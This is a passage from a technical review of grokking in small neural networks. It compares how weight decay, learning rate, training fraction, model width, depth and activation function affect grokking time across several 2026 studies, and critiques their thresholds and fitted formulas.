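The effect of λ = 1 with AdamW varies widely between experiments. In Kataria's sweep, it is about the smallest weight decay at which networks grok reliably. In Verma's sweep, it is 63 times the threshold, and it is well inside the working range of Manir and Rupa's transformer. It prevented all learning in Ootani's network, but the perceptrons of Truong and colleagues generalized faster as λ rose from 1 to 8.

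These results are compatible because the experiments differ in network, training fraction, learning rate and budget, but none of the numbers can serve as a general threshold for λ.

### Too slow, or never?

The lower threshold could be an artifact of when training stops. Suppose every network eventually generalizes, after C/λ steps for some constant C. An experimenter who stops all runs after T steps will see generalization only for λ above C/T and will find a sharp threshold there, even though the runs below it would also have generalized with more training.

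Manir and Rupa's failures at weak decay look like this. The transformer's mean delay at λ = 0.1 was about 203,000 steps, so a 1/λ law predicts about two million at λ = 0.01, five times the budget. For the perceptron, scaling up the delay at λ = 0.0001 gives a prediction of 440,000 steps at λ = 0.00005, slightly more than the budget. One run of three generalized at that decay, after a delay of 388,000 steps. At λ = 0.00001 the prediction is 2.2 million steps, and no run generalized.

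For his own threshold, Verma derives a formula that depends on the budget. It assumes that a network generalizes once its weight norm has covered 99% of the way to its final value:

λ_c = ln(100) / (ηκT)

The factor κ describes how much faster the norm shrinks than the nominal rate. With κ = 18.6, fitted to one run, and T = 20,000, the formula gives a threshold of 0.0124, which lies inside the measured interval. This agreement is weak evidence because the threshold depends on the choice of 99%, and using 90% instead would halve it to 0.0062. Across five seeds, κ ranged from 8.1 to 19.2, and only three of the resulting thresholds fell inside the interval. The formula implies that doubling the budget halves the threshold, whatever its exact value.

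Two of Verma's other results also suggest that 0.0158 is not a fixed limit. In a separate experiment on attention heads, all ten unmodified control runs at λ = 0.015 generalized. If each run had about a one-half chance of generalizing, as the logistic fit implies, all ten would do so about once in a thousand such experiments. Another sweep, pooled over four operations and stopped after 10,000 epochs, gave a lower threshold of 0.0077. Extrapolating the measured times to that weight decay, with either the slope of 0.86 or 30 + 106/λ, gives 9,900 to 13,800 epochs, close to where those runs stopped.

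However, the same extrapolations give only 5,300 to 6,700 epochs at λ = 0.0158, far fewer than the 20,000 in Verma's formula. The training budget can explain this threshold only if the runs in the main sweep stopped much earlier, or if networks with weak decay are slower than the extrapolations suggest.

Longer runs could show whether networks below the reported threshold never generalize or just need more time. An experimenter would train ten or more seeds at each of several decays below the threshold, holding the learning rate constant, and refit λ_c after one, two, four and eight times the original budget. If the failed runs were just slow, λ_c would keep falling in inverse proportion to the budget, from 0.0158 to about 0.002 at eight times the original. If networks below some decay never generalize, λ_c would level off above zero. Runs that hadn't generalized by the end would have to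 be counted as taking longer than the budget. Manir and Rupa leave such runs out of their mean delays, which makes the slowest settings look faster than they are.

Truong and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the weight norm. When they held the norm of a perceptron at 1.3 times its usual value, with a learning rate of 0.001, no run generalized within 20,000 steps. They at first took this as proof that a high norm prevents grokking, but by step 30,000 at least 12 of the 16 seeds had generalized. When they repeated the experiment with a budget of 160,000 steps, all 12 seeds generalized before step 47,000, so the budget could not have cut off any slower runs.

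For Verma's network, the two extrapolations give a grokking time between about 57,000 and 106,000 epochs at λ = 0.001. If ten networks trained at this weight decay still had not generalized after 500,000 epochs, a real threshold would be likely.

The experiment would also need runs with no weight decay, because networks can generalize without it. Power and colleagues' division run did so after close to a million steps. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) used AdamW with λ = 0 to lengthen the delay before generalization, and trained on five operations modulo 97 until held-out accuracy reached 95%. In a set-up where networks generalize at λ = 0, a lower threshold for weight decay can only concern when they generalize, not whether they do.

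## Learning rate and its product with weight decay

Most weight-decay sweeps keep the learning rate η fixed, but η affects both stages of a grokking run. It scales the updates that fit the training data, and it also affects how fast the weights shrink afterwards, through the decay time 1/(ηλ). The weight decay λ acts mainly on the second stage.

### What the two roles predict

Since AdamW moves each weight by roughly η per step, the memorization time should be proportional to 1/η if the weights have to travel a certain distance, and it should hardly depend on λ. For the delay, *Omnigrok* predicted a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* derives a similar formula, up to a constant factor:

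T_grok − T_mem ≈ (1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post)

V_mem is the squared weight norm when the network has fitted the data, V_post is the squared norm after it has generalized, and γ is the rate at which the norm contracts per step. In the paper's experiments, V_mem was 7.5 to 28.5 times V_post, so the logarithm of the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 3.3. If γ is close to ηλ, the delay should therefore be a few decay times.

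Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, derive the same two stages for a broad class of training errors when weight decay is weak. They study gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent in which the weights move continuously. The network first fits the data as if there were no decay, and after a time of order 1/λ it slowly starts to reduce its norm. One unit of this time corresponds to 1/η steps, so the slow stage starts after about 1/(ηλ) steps.

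An invented example shows how the two settings differ if both predictions hold exactly:

| η | λ | T_mem | Delay | Delay ÷ T_mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 500 | 2,500 | 5 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 250 | 1,250 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 500 | 1,250 | 2.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 250 | 2,500 | 10 |

Raising the learning rate η alone speeds up the whole run without changing the shape of its curves. Raising the weight decay λ alone shortens the delay between memorization and generalization. If η doubles and λ halves, that delay stays the same.

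The actual contraction rate differs somewhat from ηλ. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* measured a rate of 1.41ηλ with AdamW. Verma's fit gives a factor of 18.6, but appears to measure time in epochs of nine to ten steps, which would make the rate about 2ηλ per step.

### The learning-rate map

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (February 2026) varies η while holding λ at 1. The author trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, using six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01 and three seeds for each combination, for 108 runs in all. At every rate, networks generalized on addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², but not on a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab.

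For the four operations that networks learned, the mean grokking time fell from about 136,000 steps at the lowest rate to about 200 at the highest. That is a factor of 680 for a 333-fold change in η, slightly more than proportional. In decay times, the grokking time changed much less. The last row shows a separate experiment on addition, with three layers and weaker decay:

| η | λ | Decay time in steps | Mean grokking time in steps | Grokking time in decay times |
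|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 1 | 33,000 | 136,000 | 4.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,700 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| 0.00005 | 0.1 | 200,000 | 570,000 | 2.9 |

(The paper's discussion mentions about 1,000 steps at η = 0.01, which does not match the 200 in its results.)

The paper concludes that the learning rate does not affect which operations a network can learn. For the slowest runs, that conclusion depends on the training budget. If they had the 200,000 steps allowed in the main experiments, they finished with a third of the budget left. At η = 0.00001, four decay times would take 400,000 steps, which is over budget, so the same networks would be classified as memorizing. Lack of time is less likely to explain why two operations were never learned, because 200,000 steps at η = 0.01 are 2,000 decay times.

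The author also distinguishes three regimes along the learning-rate axis, separate from comprehension, grokking, memorization and confusion. They depend on a curvature measure of how closely the direction of training aligns with the directions in which the order of two updates matters. This alignment was weaker than chance at η = 0.0001 ("overdamped"), stronger than chance at 0.01 ("underdamped") and in between at 0.001 ("critically damped").

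At learning rates of 0.003 and above, networks generalized in under 1,000 steps, and the delay faded because fitting and generalizing overlapped. A uniform speed-up would not produce this overlap. On addition at η = 0.001, networks had fitted their data by step 500 and generalized at about step 2,900. A tenfold speed-up would have them fit by step 50 and generalize at about step 290, leaving the same proportional gap.

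One explanation is that fitting speeds up less than generalization does. Fifty steps are only about five passes through the training data, which may be too few to memorize it at any learning rate. The measurements may also be too coarse, since the grokking times the paper lists for single runs are multiples of 100 steps. At that spacing, a run that generalizes at step 200 has hardly any earlier measurements.

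### Holding the weight norm fixed

Truong and colleagues (June 2026) separated the two roles of η experimentally. They first trained perceptrons freely at λ = 3 and varied η over a ten-fold range. The grokking time changed seven-fold, but the weight norm at generalization was 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1, a variation of less than 1%. The learning rate changed how soon the network reached this norm but had almost no effect on its value. On sparse parity, where the network has to find the few bits in a string that determine the answer, a four-fold change in η similarly changed the time about four-fold and the norm by about 3%.

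In the second experiment, they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value. This removes nearly all of the learning rate's effect through weight decay. Decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, 1 − ηλ, and the rescaling cancels it. What remains is the effect of η on the gradient updates. The table gives median grokking times over 16 seeds for addition modulo 59:

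| Norm relative to usual | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 | Slowest ÷ fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 | 2.5 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 | 3.2 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 | 1.7 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 | 1.7 |

Truong and colleagues describe the effect of η as about two-fold. In free training, an eight-fold change in η would change the time by a factor of nearly six, if the seven-fold change in time over a ten-fold range of η is typical. Much of the learning rate's effect therefore seems to come from its influence on how fast the weights shrink. This comparison is approximate because the free runs used λ = 3 and the others used λ = 1.

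The norm had a much larger effect than η. At η = 0.001, going from the lowest norm to the highest made the network 19 times slower. Only a small part of this difference can be explained by the effective learning rate, which falls as the norm grows because an update of a given size changes large weights by a smaller proportion. The highest norm is only about 1.5 times the lowest, and lowering η by a factor of eight made networks at most 3.2 times slower.

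### Where layer normalization breaks the explanation

Layer normalization rescales a network's activations to a standard size. If all the weights feeding into it shrink, its output hardly changes, so the total weight norm reveals little about what the network computes. In a one-layer attention model with layer normalization, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at generalization changed with both the training fraction and the learning rate. Only the norm of the unembedding, the final weights that turn activations into scores for the answers, stayed steady, varying by about 4% over a ten-fold range of learning rates. Holding the norm of any single group of weights fixed only weakly affected the grokking time, by at most about two-fold for the unembedding.

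The decay time can still be a useful unit in such networks. The transformers in the February 2026 map also use layer normalization, yet they generalized after two to four decay times at every rate in the table. Wang and Aitchison showed that the decay time also measures how long old updates influence the weights, which may explain this result. If so, a network with layer normalization would need a few decay times to forget what it memorized, even if the total norm doesn't matter.

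Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found that the position of the normalization also strongly affects how fast transformers grok. They examined the readout scale as well, which researchers use to control how much a network changes its internal features during training. In their experiments, the learning rate and weight decay confounded the effect of the readout scale, so testing it at a single η and λ could be misleading.

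### The 2026 sweeps in decay times

If networks with weak decay fail only because training stops too soon, the border of memorization should lie at about the same number of decay times in every study. Pracher and colleagues' theory predicts such a border for a given network and task. The table compares the training budgets of several sweeps, with epochs converted to steps:

| Study | η | λ | Decay time in steps | Budget in steps | Budget in decay times | Runs that generalized |
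|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ootani | 0.003 | 0.01 | 33,000 | 7,500 | 0.2 | 27% |
| Ootani | 0.003 | 0.1 | 3,300 | 7,500 | 2.3 | 90% |
| Ootani | 0.003 | 1 | 330 | 7,500 | 23 | 0% |
| Verma, four operations | 0.001 | 0.0077 | 130,000 | about 95,000 | 0.7 | half (fitted) |
| Verma, addition | 0.001 | 0.0158 | 63,000 | about 190,000 | 3 | half (fitted) |
| Manir and Rupa, transformer | 0.001 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 4 | 0 of 3 |
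| Manir and Rupa, transformer | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 40 | 3 of 3 |

Verma's budget for addition is the least certain entry, because it assumes the 20,000 epochs of the threshold formula.

The thresholds differ between studies when measured in decay times. For Ootani's network, the change comes between 0.2 and 2.3 decay times. Verma's thresholds are at 0.7 and 3, and Manir and Rupa's transformer needed more than 4. The thresholds agree at least as well when measured by weight decay λ alone, where all of them lie between about 0.008 and 0.1.

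The training fraction explains part of the mismatch. Ootani trained on 80% of the table, Verma on half and Manir and Rupa on 20%. Kataria trained two networks on addition with the same η = 0.01 and λ = 0.3, so both had a decay time of 333 steps. The network trained on half the table took 1,360 steps on average to generalize, or about 4 decay times, while the one trained on 30% took 5,660 steps, or 17 decay times. The second network was also narrower, but Kataria found that width mattered much less than the amount of data. The decay time is therefore most useful for comparing runs that share a network, a task and a training fraction.

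### Equal products with different outcomes

Kataria's grid is also a direct test of whether the product ηλ determines the regime. Four combinations have the same decay time of 333 steps, and the budget of 150,000 steps is 450 decay times for each:

| η | λ | Share that generalized at this λ, over all learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1 | below 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | not stated |
| 0.003 | 1 | nearly all |
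| 0.001 | 3 | nearly all |

Networks mostly generalized at λ = 1 and above for all learning rates up to 0.03, and the border of the memorization region mainly followed λ. If only the product ηλ mattered, the border would run diagonally across the map, and a higher η could make up for a lower λ.

At a learning rate of η = 0.003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, all five networks in a repeated experiment generalized, after 13,120 steps on average. Kataria's conjecture that a memorizing network never generalizes below λ ≈ 1, however long it trains, therefore does not hold in general.

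AdamW's update rule suggests why λ could matter separately. If a weight's average update is u, the weight stops changing when the update and the decay cancel:

ηλw = −ηu, so w = −u/λ

This value depends on λ but not on the learning rate, which only determines how fast the weight approaches it. For an update of size 0.1, the weight settles at a size of 0.1 if λ = 1 and at 1 if λ = 0.1. Real updates change as the weights change, so this calculation does not predict where the border lies. It agrees with the free runs of Truong and colleagues, in which the norm at generalization depended on λ but hardly on η.

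### When the learning rate is too high

One upper limit on η comes from overshooting. If the error is a quadratic function of a weight, with curvature L, plain gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηL at every step. When ηL = 3, this factor is −2, so each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum and twice as far away. Training diverges once η exceeds 2/L. AdamW rescales its gradients, so its limit is different, but its steps can also overshoot.

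In Kataria's sweep, 28 of the 384 runs diverged, all at high η and low λ. Kataria excluded them from the success rate, which was 297 of 356 runs, or 83%. Counting them as failures would lower it to 77%. On a map with four regimes, they would probably fall under confusion. Divergence may also explain part of the poor result at η = 0.03 and λ = 0.1. The proof in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* assumes that η is below λ/L, so it allows higher learning rates when decay is stronger. This is a condition of the proof, not a measured limit, but it is consistent with where Kataria's runs diverged.

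Strong weight decay sets a second limit because it erases updates too quickly. This happens in the confusion corner of Liu and colleagues' toy-model phase diagrams, where the decay time was ten steps. The decay time that marks this limit varies between networks. Ootani's network failed with a decay time of 330 steps, while most of Kataria's networks generalized even at η = 0.03 and λ = 3, where the decay time is 11 steps.

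Rapid forgetting is an unlikely cause of Ootani's failures, since 330 steps cover 66 passes through the 80 training examples. The size of the weights may matter more. AdamW's updates are seldom much larger than one, so weight decay keeps most weights below about 1/λ. A network that represents each symbol with only 16 numbers may need larger weights than a wide network. Training it at λ = 1 with a lower learning rate and proportionally more steps would test this. Failure would suggest that λ itself is the cause, while success would suggest the learning rate or its product with λ.

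The 2026 sweeps have not shown an upper limit on η alone at λ = 1. The transformers in the February map still generalized at 0.01, the highest rate tested, though gradient clipping may have prevented divergence. Nearly all of Kataria's perceptrons at λ = 1 generalized at rates up to 0.03.

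## One formula for grokking time

Kataria varied four settings together and summarized the result in a single formula. The networks were perceptrons with two hidden layers, trained with AdamW on the whole training set at every step. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. For each task, the sweep combined three widths H (128, 256 and 512 units per layer, or roughly 100,000 to 960,000 parameters) with four values each of the training fraction f, the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. Each of the 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 384 combinations had one run of at most 150,000 steps. Training diverged in 28 runs. Of the other 356, 297 generalized and 59 did not.

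The paper calls all 297 runs grokking, but the delay between memorizing and generalizing ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. The fastest would count as comprehension under the 1,000-step cut-off that Liu and colleagues used.

### How a regression gives the exponents

The formula assumes that the grokking time is a constant multiplied by a power of each setting. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

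ln T_grok = ln C + α_H ln H + α_f ln f + α_η ln η + α_λ ln λ

The unknown exponents now enter linearly, so ordinary linear regression can find them. It picks the values that minimize the total squared difference between the predicted and measured logarithms over the 297 runs. The result was

T_grok ∝ H^(−0.27) f^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

| Setting | Range in the sweep | Exponent | Standard error | Predicted speed-up over the range |
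|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training fraction f | 0.3 to 0.97 | −2.04 | 0.12 | 11-fold |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 to 3 | −0.64 | 0.05 | 9-fold |
| Learning rate η | 0.001 to 0.03 | −0.50 | 0.04 | 5.5-fold |
| Width H | 128 to 512 | −0.27 | 0.10 | 1.5-fold |

R² was 0.73, which means that the formula accounts for 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time.

For example, the narrowest network on addition with f = 0.3, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.3 needed 5,660 steps on average. Doubling f to 0.6 multiplies the predicted time by 2^(−2.04) = 0.24, and raising λ from 0.3 to 1 multiplies it by 3.33^(−0.64) = 0.46. Together, the two changes reduce the predicted time by a factor of about nine, to roughly 640 steps.

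### Do the data dominate?

Kataria concludes that the amount of data is the dominant driver of the transition, because its exponent is nearly eight times that of width. But an exponent gives the effect of a proportional change, and some settings can vary by a larger factor than others. The training fraction cannot exceed 1, so it can't double once it is above one half, while weight decay varied 30-fold in the same sweep. Over the ranges covered, the formula gives data and weight decay nearly the same effect on grokking time, 11-fold and 9-fold. If the exponent held down to a weight decay of 0.03, starting the sweep there instead of at 0.1 would have given weight decay the larger effect, at 19-fold.

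Weight decay also has the strongest rank correlation with grokking time in the paper. A correlation of −1 would mean that grokking time always falls as a setting rises. The values were −0.52 for λ, −0.41 for f, −0.28 for η and −0.08 for H.

More data also has a smaller advantage when measured in total computation instead of steps. Doubling f makes a network generalize in a quarter of the steps, but each step processes twice as many examples, so the total computation only halves. Doubling the width saves about a sixth of the steps but makes each one take roughly four times as much computation. Total computation therefore rises with width, as H^1.73, and the narrowest network that can do the task always uses the least. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, by Kataria, likens this to the trade-off in training large language models, but there each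 computing budget has a best model size, and the formula has no such optimum.

The weak effect of width may be specific to these perceptrons. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on half of the modular division table and found that the time to generalize scaled as the number of parameters to the power −1.11. At that rate, increasing the number of parameters from 100,000 to 960,000 would make generalization 12 times faster, which matches the speed-up across the whole range of training fractions in the perceptron sweep.

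### When one setting changes the effect of another

A formula with one exponent per setting assumes that, for example, doubling the weight decay shortens grokking time by the same factor at every training fraction. To relax this assumption, Kataria added the product of each pair of logarithms to the regression, along with a term for the task, which raised R² to 0.82.

The product of ln f and ln λ has a coefficient of +0.38, so the effective exponent of λ becomes less negative as f grows, and data and weight decay partly substitute for each other. With natural logarithms, the exponent differs by 0.38 × ln(0.97/0.3) ≈ 0.45 between the smallest and largest training fractions. A tenfold increase in λ therefore speeds up grokking by a factor nearly three times as large at f = 0.3 as at f = 0.97.

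The paper's descriptions of the other three significant interactions contradict the signs of the coefficients. It says a higher learning rate helps more when data are plentiful, but a coefficient of +0.50 means it helps less. It also says wider networks gain more from a higher learning rate and are less sensitive to weight decay, but the coefficients (+0.35 and −0.23) mean the opposite.

For data and learning rate, the measured times agree with the coefficient rather than the description. Kataria trained ten of the settings five times each to check how much the results vary between seeds. The table gives the mean grokking time for each of these settings, the formula's prediction without interactions, and the same mean expressed in decay times. The constant C is chosen to match the run with 1,360 steps.

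| f | Task and width | η | λ | Mean T_grok | Formula | Mean in decay times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | addition, 128 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 5,660 | 5,600 | 17 |
| 0.3 | division, 256 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 11,060 | 8,500 | 10 |
| 0.5 | addition, 512 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1,360 | 1,360 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | division, 256 | 0.003 | 1 | 860 | 1,390 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | division, 128 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 13,120 | 7,300 | 3.9 |
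| 0.7 | addition, 256 | 0.01 | 1 | 300 | 380 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | division, 128 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 1,480 | 1,820 | 1.3 |
| 0.97 | division, 512 | 0.01 | 3 | 350 | 80 | 11 |
| 0.97 | division, 128 | 0.003 | 1 | 420 | 430 | 1.3 |
| 0.97 | addition, 256 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 1,060 | 1,340 | 0.3 |

At f = 0.5, the slowest of the three settings took 15 times as many steps to grok as the fastest, but all three took between 2.6 and 4.1 decay times. At f = 0.97, the decay time varied 100-fold while the grokking time varied only threefold. A likely reason is that a network trained on nearly the whole table has hardly any delay for weight decay to shorten. If so, the overall exponents of −0.50 and −0.64 would be averages over a region where ηλ determines the grokking time and one where it hardly matters.

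The formula is within a factor of two for nine of the ten settings, but those settings belong to the sweep used to fit it. A stricter check left out all runs at one value of a setting, refitted the formula with interaction terms, and predicted the missing runs. Depending on the setting, the median error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and a tenth of the predictions were off by more than a factor of 2.5 to 3.4. That is accurate enough for planning the next run in the same sweep. The companion paper offers the formula as a way to set computing budgets without pilot runs, but a different network or task would still require at least one run to find the constant C, and probably more to check the exponents.

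Even with interaction terms, the formula leaves 18% of the variance unexplained. Random initialization accounts for only 1% to 2%. The rest more likely comes from the formula's shape than from settings outside the sweep. A power law in f, for instance, cannot follow the steeper rise in waiting time near the critical training fraction. Kataria attributes most of the unexplained variance to those settings, but a setting that is the same in every run cannot make the runs differ.

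### The 59 runs that never generalized

The regression uses only runs that generalized within 150,000 steps, so it excludes the slow runs, most of which had weak weight decay.

Suppose, for example, that grokking time is exactly proportional to 1/λ, but half of the networks are four times slower than the rest for a reason the formula doesn't include. At λ = 1, the two halves need 10,000 and 40,000 steps. At λ = 0.1, they need 100,000 and 400,000, and the slower half run out of budget before they grok. The geometric mean of the recorded times (the relevant average, since the regression works with logarithms) then rises from 20,000 to 100,000 steps, a factor of 5 instead of 10. The fitted exponent is therefore −0.70, although the true one is −1.

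Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for data such as patients who are still alive when a study ends, avoids discarding such runs. Kataria used a Weibull model, in which the probability that a network has not generalized by step t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The time scale s is a power law in the settings, and k describes how the chance of generalizing changes during training. Each run that generalized contributes the probability density at its grokking time to the likelihood, while each of the 59 runs that didn't generalize contributes S(150,000), the probability of taking at least that long to generalize. The fit can therefore include those 59 runs without assuming grokking times for them.

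All exponents had the same signs as in the simple regression. The model correctly predicted which of two runs would generalize sooner 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kataria does not report the sizes of the exponents from this fit, so it is unclear how much the simple regression underestimates the effect of weight decay.

The fitted k was 1.4, which mainly reflects the size of the formula's errors. Repeated runs at one setting typically differed by only about 8%, which would correspond to a k of about 16. A k above 1 means that the chance of generalizing per step increases over time, so Kataria takes the fitted value as a sign that the transition accelerates once it has begun, but it is weak evidence about the course of a single run.

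### The boundary near λ = 1

Kataria describes the rise in the success rate between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 as a sharp boundary and says that generalization below it is suppressed "regardless of training duration". The proposed explanation is that weak decay leaves the memorizing solution stable, so a network can stay in it forever.

The repeated runs at η = 0.003 and λ = 0.1 contradict this claim, and the paper's totals imply many more counterexamples. The sweep had 192 settings with λ = 0.1 or 0.3. Even if all 28 diverged runs and all 59 failures were among them, 105 networks would still have generalized with λ below 1.

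The position of the boundary is uncertain too. According to the paper, the share of networks that generalize rises from below 60% to above 95% within a factor of three in λ, which is one step of the grid. If that step were from 0.3 to 1, the share would be below 60% at both 0.1 and 0.3. At least 164 runs at those two values did not diverge, and more than 40% of them would have failed. That is at least 66 failures, but the whole sweep had only 59. Either the rise is more gradual than reported, or it happens between 0.1 and 0.3. Verma's transformers had a much lower threshold, at about 0.016.

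The 59 failed networks might also have generalized with training beyond the budget. The survival model in the same paper assumes that they would have, because in that model the probability that a network has still not generalized falls to zero as training continues.

### Comparison with 1/(ηλ)

If grokking time were proportional to the decay time, the exponents of η and λ would both be −1. Kataria's are −0.50 and −0.64, and the gaps are 12 and 7 standard errors wide, far more than chance would produce. Other experiments give different values:

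| Source | Network | Time measured | Exponent of η | Exponent of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kataria | perceptrons | T_grok | −0.50 | −0.64 |
| *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* | one-layer transformer | delay | −1.02 | −1.26 |
| *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* | one-layer transformer | T_grok | −1.6 | −0.78 |
| Song and Ye | two-layer transformers | T_grok | not given | −0.51 |

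(The exponents for *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* come from the end points of its sweeps.)

The disagreement arises partly because the theory is about the delay, while most of these exponents describe T_grok. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, T_grok fell from 12,700 steps at λ = 0.1 to 2,100 at λ = 1. The delay fell from about 12,000 steps to 1,000, which gives an exponent of about −1.1. Fitting the delay instead of T_grok would probably bring Kataria's exponents closer to −1 as well, especially at high training fractions. Including the slow runs should have a similar effect.

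At f = 0.5, Kataria's measurements already agree with the theory. On division with η = 0.003, the mean grokking time fell from 13,120 steps at λ = 0.1 to 860 at λ = 1. After allowing for the difference in width, the exponent of λ is −1.1.

The weight norms support the same conclusion. In 14 runs with a clear delay, the norm at generalization was typically 0.42 times its value at memorization. Weight decay alone would shrink the norm this much in ln(1/0.42) = 0.87 decay times. However, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* reports that the weights of perceptrons contracted at only 0.21 times the nominal rate. At that rate, the same shrinkage would take 4.1 decay times. The three settings at f = 0.5 took between 2.6 and 4.1 decay times.

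Song and Ye's exponent is harder to reconcile with the theory. They calculated it only for network widths at which every run finished, so missing runs cannot have flattened it, and they consider it incompatible with 1/(ηλ) as a complete law. Normalization may be responsible. In a simpler network, they measured an exponent of −0.94 without normalization and −0.45 when they normalized both the hidden layer and the output weights. If only the direction of the weights matters, AdamW can settle into a state where each step turns them by an angle proportional to √(ηλ). Turning steadily through a fixed angle would then take time proportional to 1/√(ηλ), so the exponents of η and λ would both be −0.5. If the turning were random instead, both would be −1. Song and Ye did not show that their transformers meet the conditions for this argument, and the argument cannot explain Kataria's exponents, because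 those perceptrons had no normalization.

An exponent of −1 would not identify the mechanism either. Pracher and colleagues point out that theories in which the network learns new internal features and theories in which the features stay fixed both predict 1/(ηλ) scaling. Kim derived this scaling for linear models, and the decay rates measured in simulations at 36 settings matched the exact prediction to within 0.01%.

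Kataria's formula and the 1/(ηλ) law differ most where training is slow. For the narrowest network with f = 0.3, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the formula predicts about 36,000 steps, well within the training budget. The runs at f = 0.3 in the table took 10 to 17 decay times, which would be 100,000 to 170,000 steps at this setting. If the 1/(ηλ) law holds there, some of the networks that Kataria counted as permanently memorizing may have been close to generalizing when training ended.

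## What changes with architecture, model size and task

The thresholds and exponents reported so far differ between studies, but the studies also used different networks. To find out how much the network matters, an experimenter can either tune the settings for each network or use the same settings for all. The two approaches seem to lead to different conclusions about architecture.

### Transformers and perceptrons, each with its own settings

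Manir and Rupa tuned each network separately. They compared the one-layer transformer and the four-layer perceptron from their weight-decay sweeps, both 512 units wide, with the same training data, optimizers and learning rates as in those sweeps. Each had five seeds and up to 600,000 steps. They later repeated the comparison with the weight decay that had seemed best for each network, and then again on multiplication. All five transformers and all five perceptrons generalized on addition at the initial settings, and all ten networks did so on multiplication. These are the mean delays in steps:

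| Task | λ, perceptron | λ, transformer | Delay, perceptron | Delay, transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, initial settings | 0.0005 | 1 | 45,600 | 50,800 | 1.11 |
| Addition, best decay for each | 0.001 | 5 | 26,800 | 50,800 | 1.90 |
| Multiplication, best decay for each | 0.001 | 5 | 24,800 | 35,200 | 1.42 |

The abstract gives the ratio of 1.11 as a main finding, but later in the paper Manir and Rupa replace it with 1.90, from what they call their definitive comparison. The ratio grew because the perceptron became faster, while the transformer's mean delay stayed the same. Manir and Rupa attribute the increase to the transformer's poorly tuned weight decay in the first comparison, but that cannot be right, because tuning the transformer better would have narrowed the gap.

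None of the three ratios is precise. In the first comparison, the delays ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps for the transformer and from 40,000 to 54,000 for the perceptron. The transformer was slightly faster by the median, at 42,000 steps against 44,000. In the other two comparisons, the difference between the means is only 1.3 to 1.4 times its standard error. The results make a tenfold gap unlikely, but they don't show which network is faster. Tuning alone can produce a gap of this size. An earlier run of the comparison, with worse settings for the transformer, gave a ratio of 2.18.

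Manir and Rupa trained the perceptron only with gradient descent and the transformer only with AdamW, so their experiment also doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of the optimizer. Transformers themselves differ in where they apply layer normalization. Singh and colleagues traced part of its effect to its position on specific pathways through the network, where it influences whether the network learns shortcuts and how widely it spreads its attention.

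### Depth and activation function

To test the effect of depth, Manir and Rupa trained perceptrons with two, four and eight layers at η = 0.01 and λ = 0.002, with five seeds each and a budget of 400,000 steps. The eight-layer network was twice as wide as the others. It also had layer normalization and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train.

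| Layers | Runs that generalized | Mean delay of those runs | Median delay of all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 72,000 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | none | none |
| 8 | 3 of 5 | 33,333 | 48,000 |

Manir and Rupa conclude that depth has a non-monotonic effect and that deeper networks need such stabilizing features. In their results, the four-layer network never fitted the training data, so it was in the confusion regime rather than stuck in a memorizing solution, as they suggest. The same kind of network generalized in all five runs when it was twice as wide and had η = 0.03 and λ = 0.0005. The failure therefore came from the combination of depth, width and optimizer settings, and is weak evidence about the effect of depth alone.

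The medians in the last column, which count failed runs as slower than all the others, are slower for eight layers than for two. The means give the opposite order, but they leave out the failed runs.

The activation function is the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Manir and Rupa compared three of them in four-layer perceptrons: ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, GELU, which is a smooth variant of ReLU, and tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of five and their mean delay:

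| Task and settings | GELU | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, width 256, η = 0.01, λ = 0.002 | 0 | 2 (266,000) | 3 (243,000) |
| Addition, width 512, η = 0.03, λ = 0.0005 | 5 (45,600) | 5 (196,800) | 2 (188,000) |
| Multiplication, width 512, λ = 0.001 | 5 (24,400) | 5 (93,200) | 3 (102,700) |

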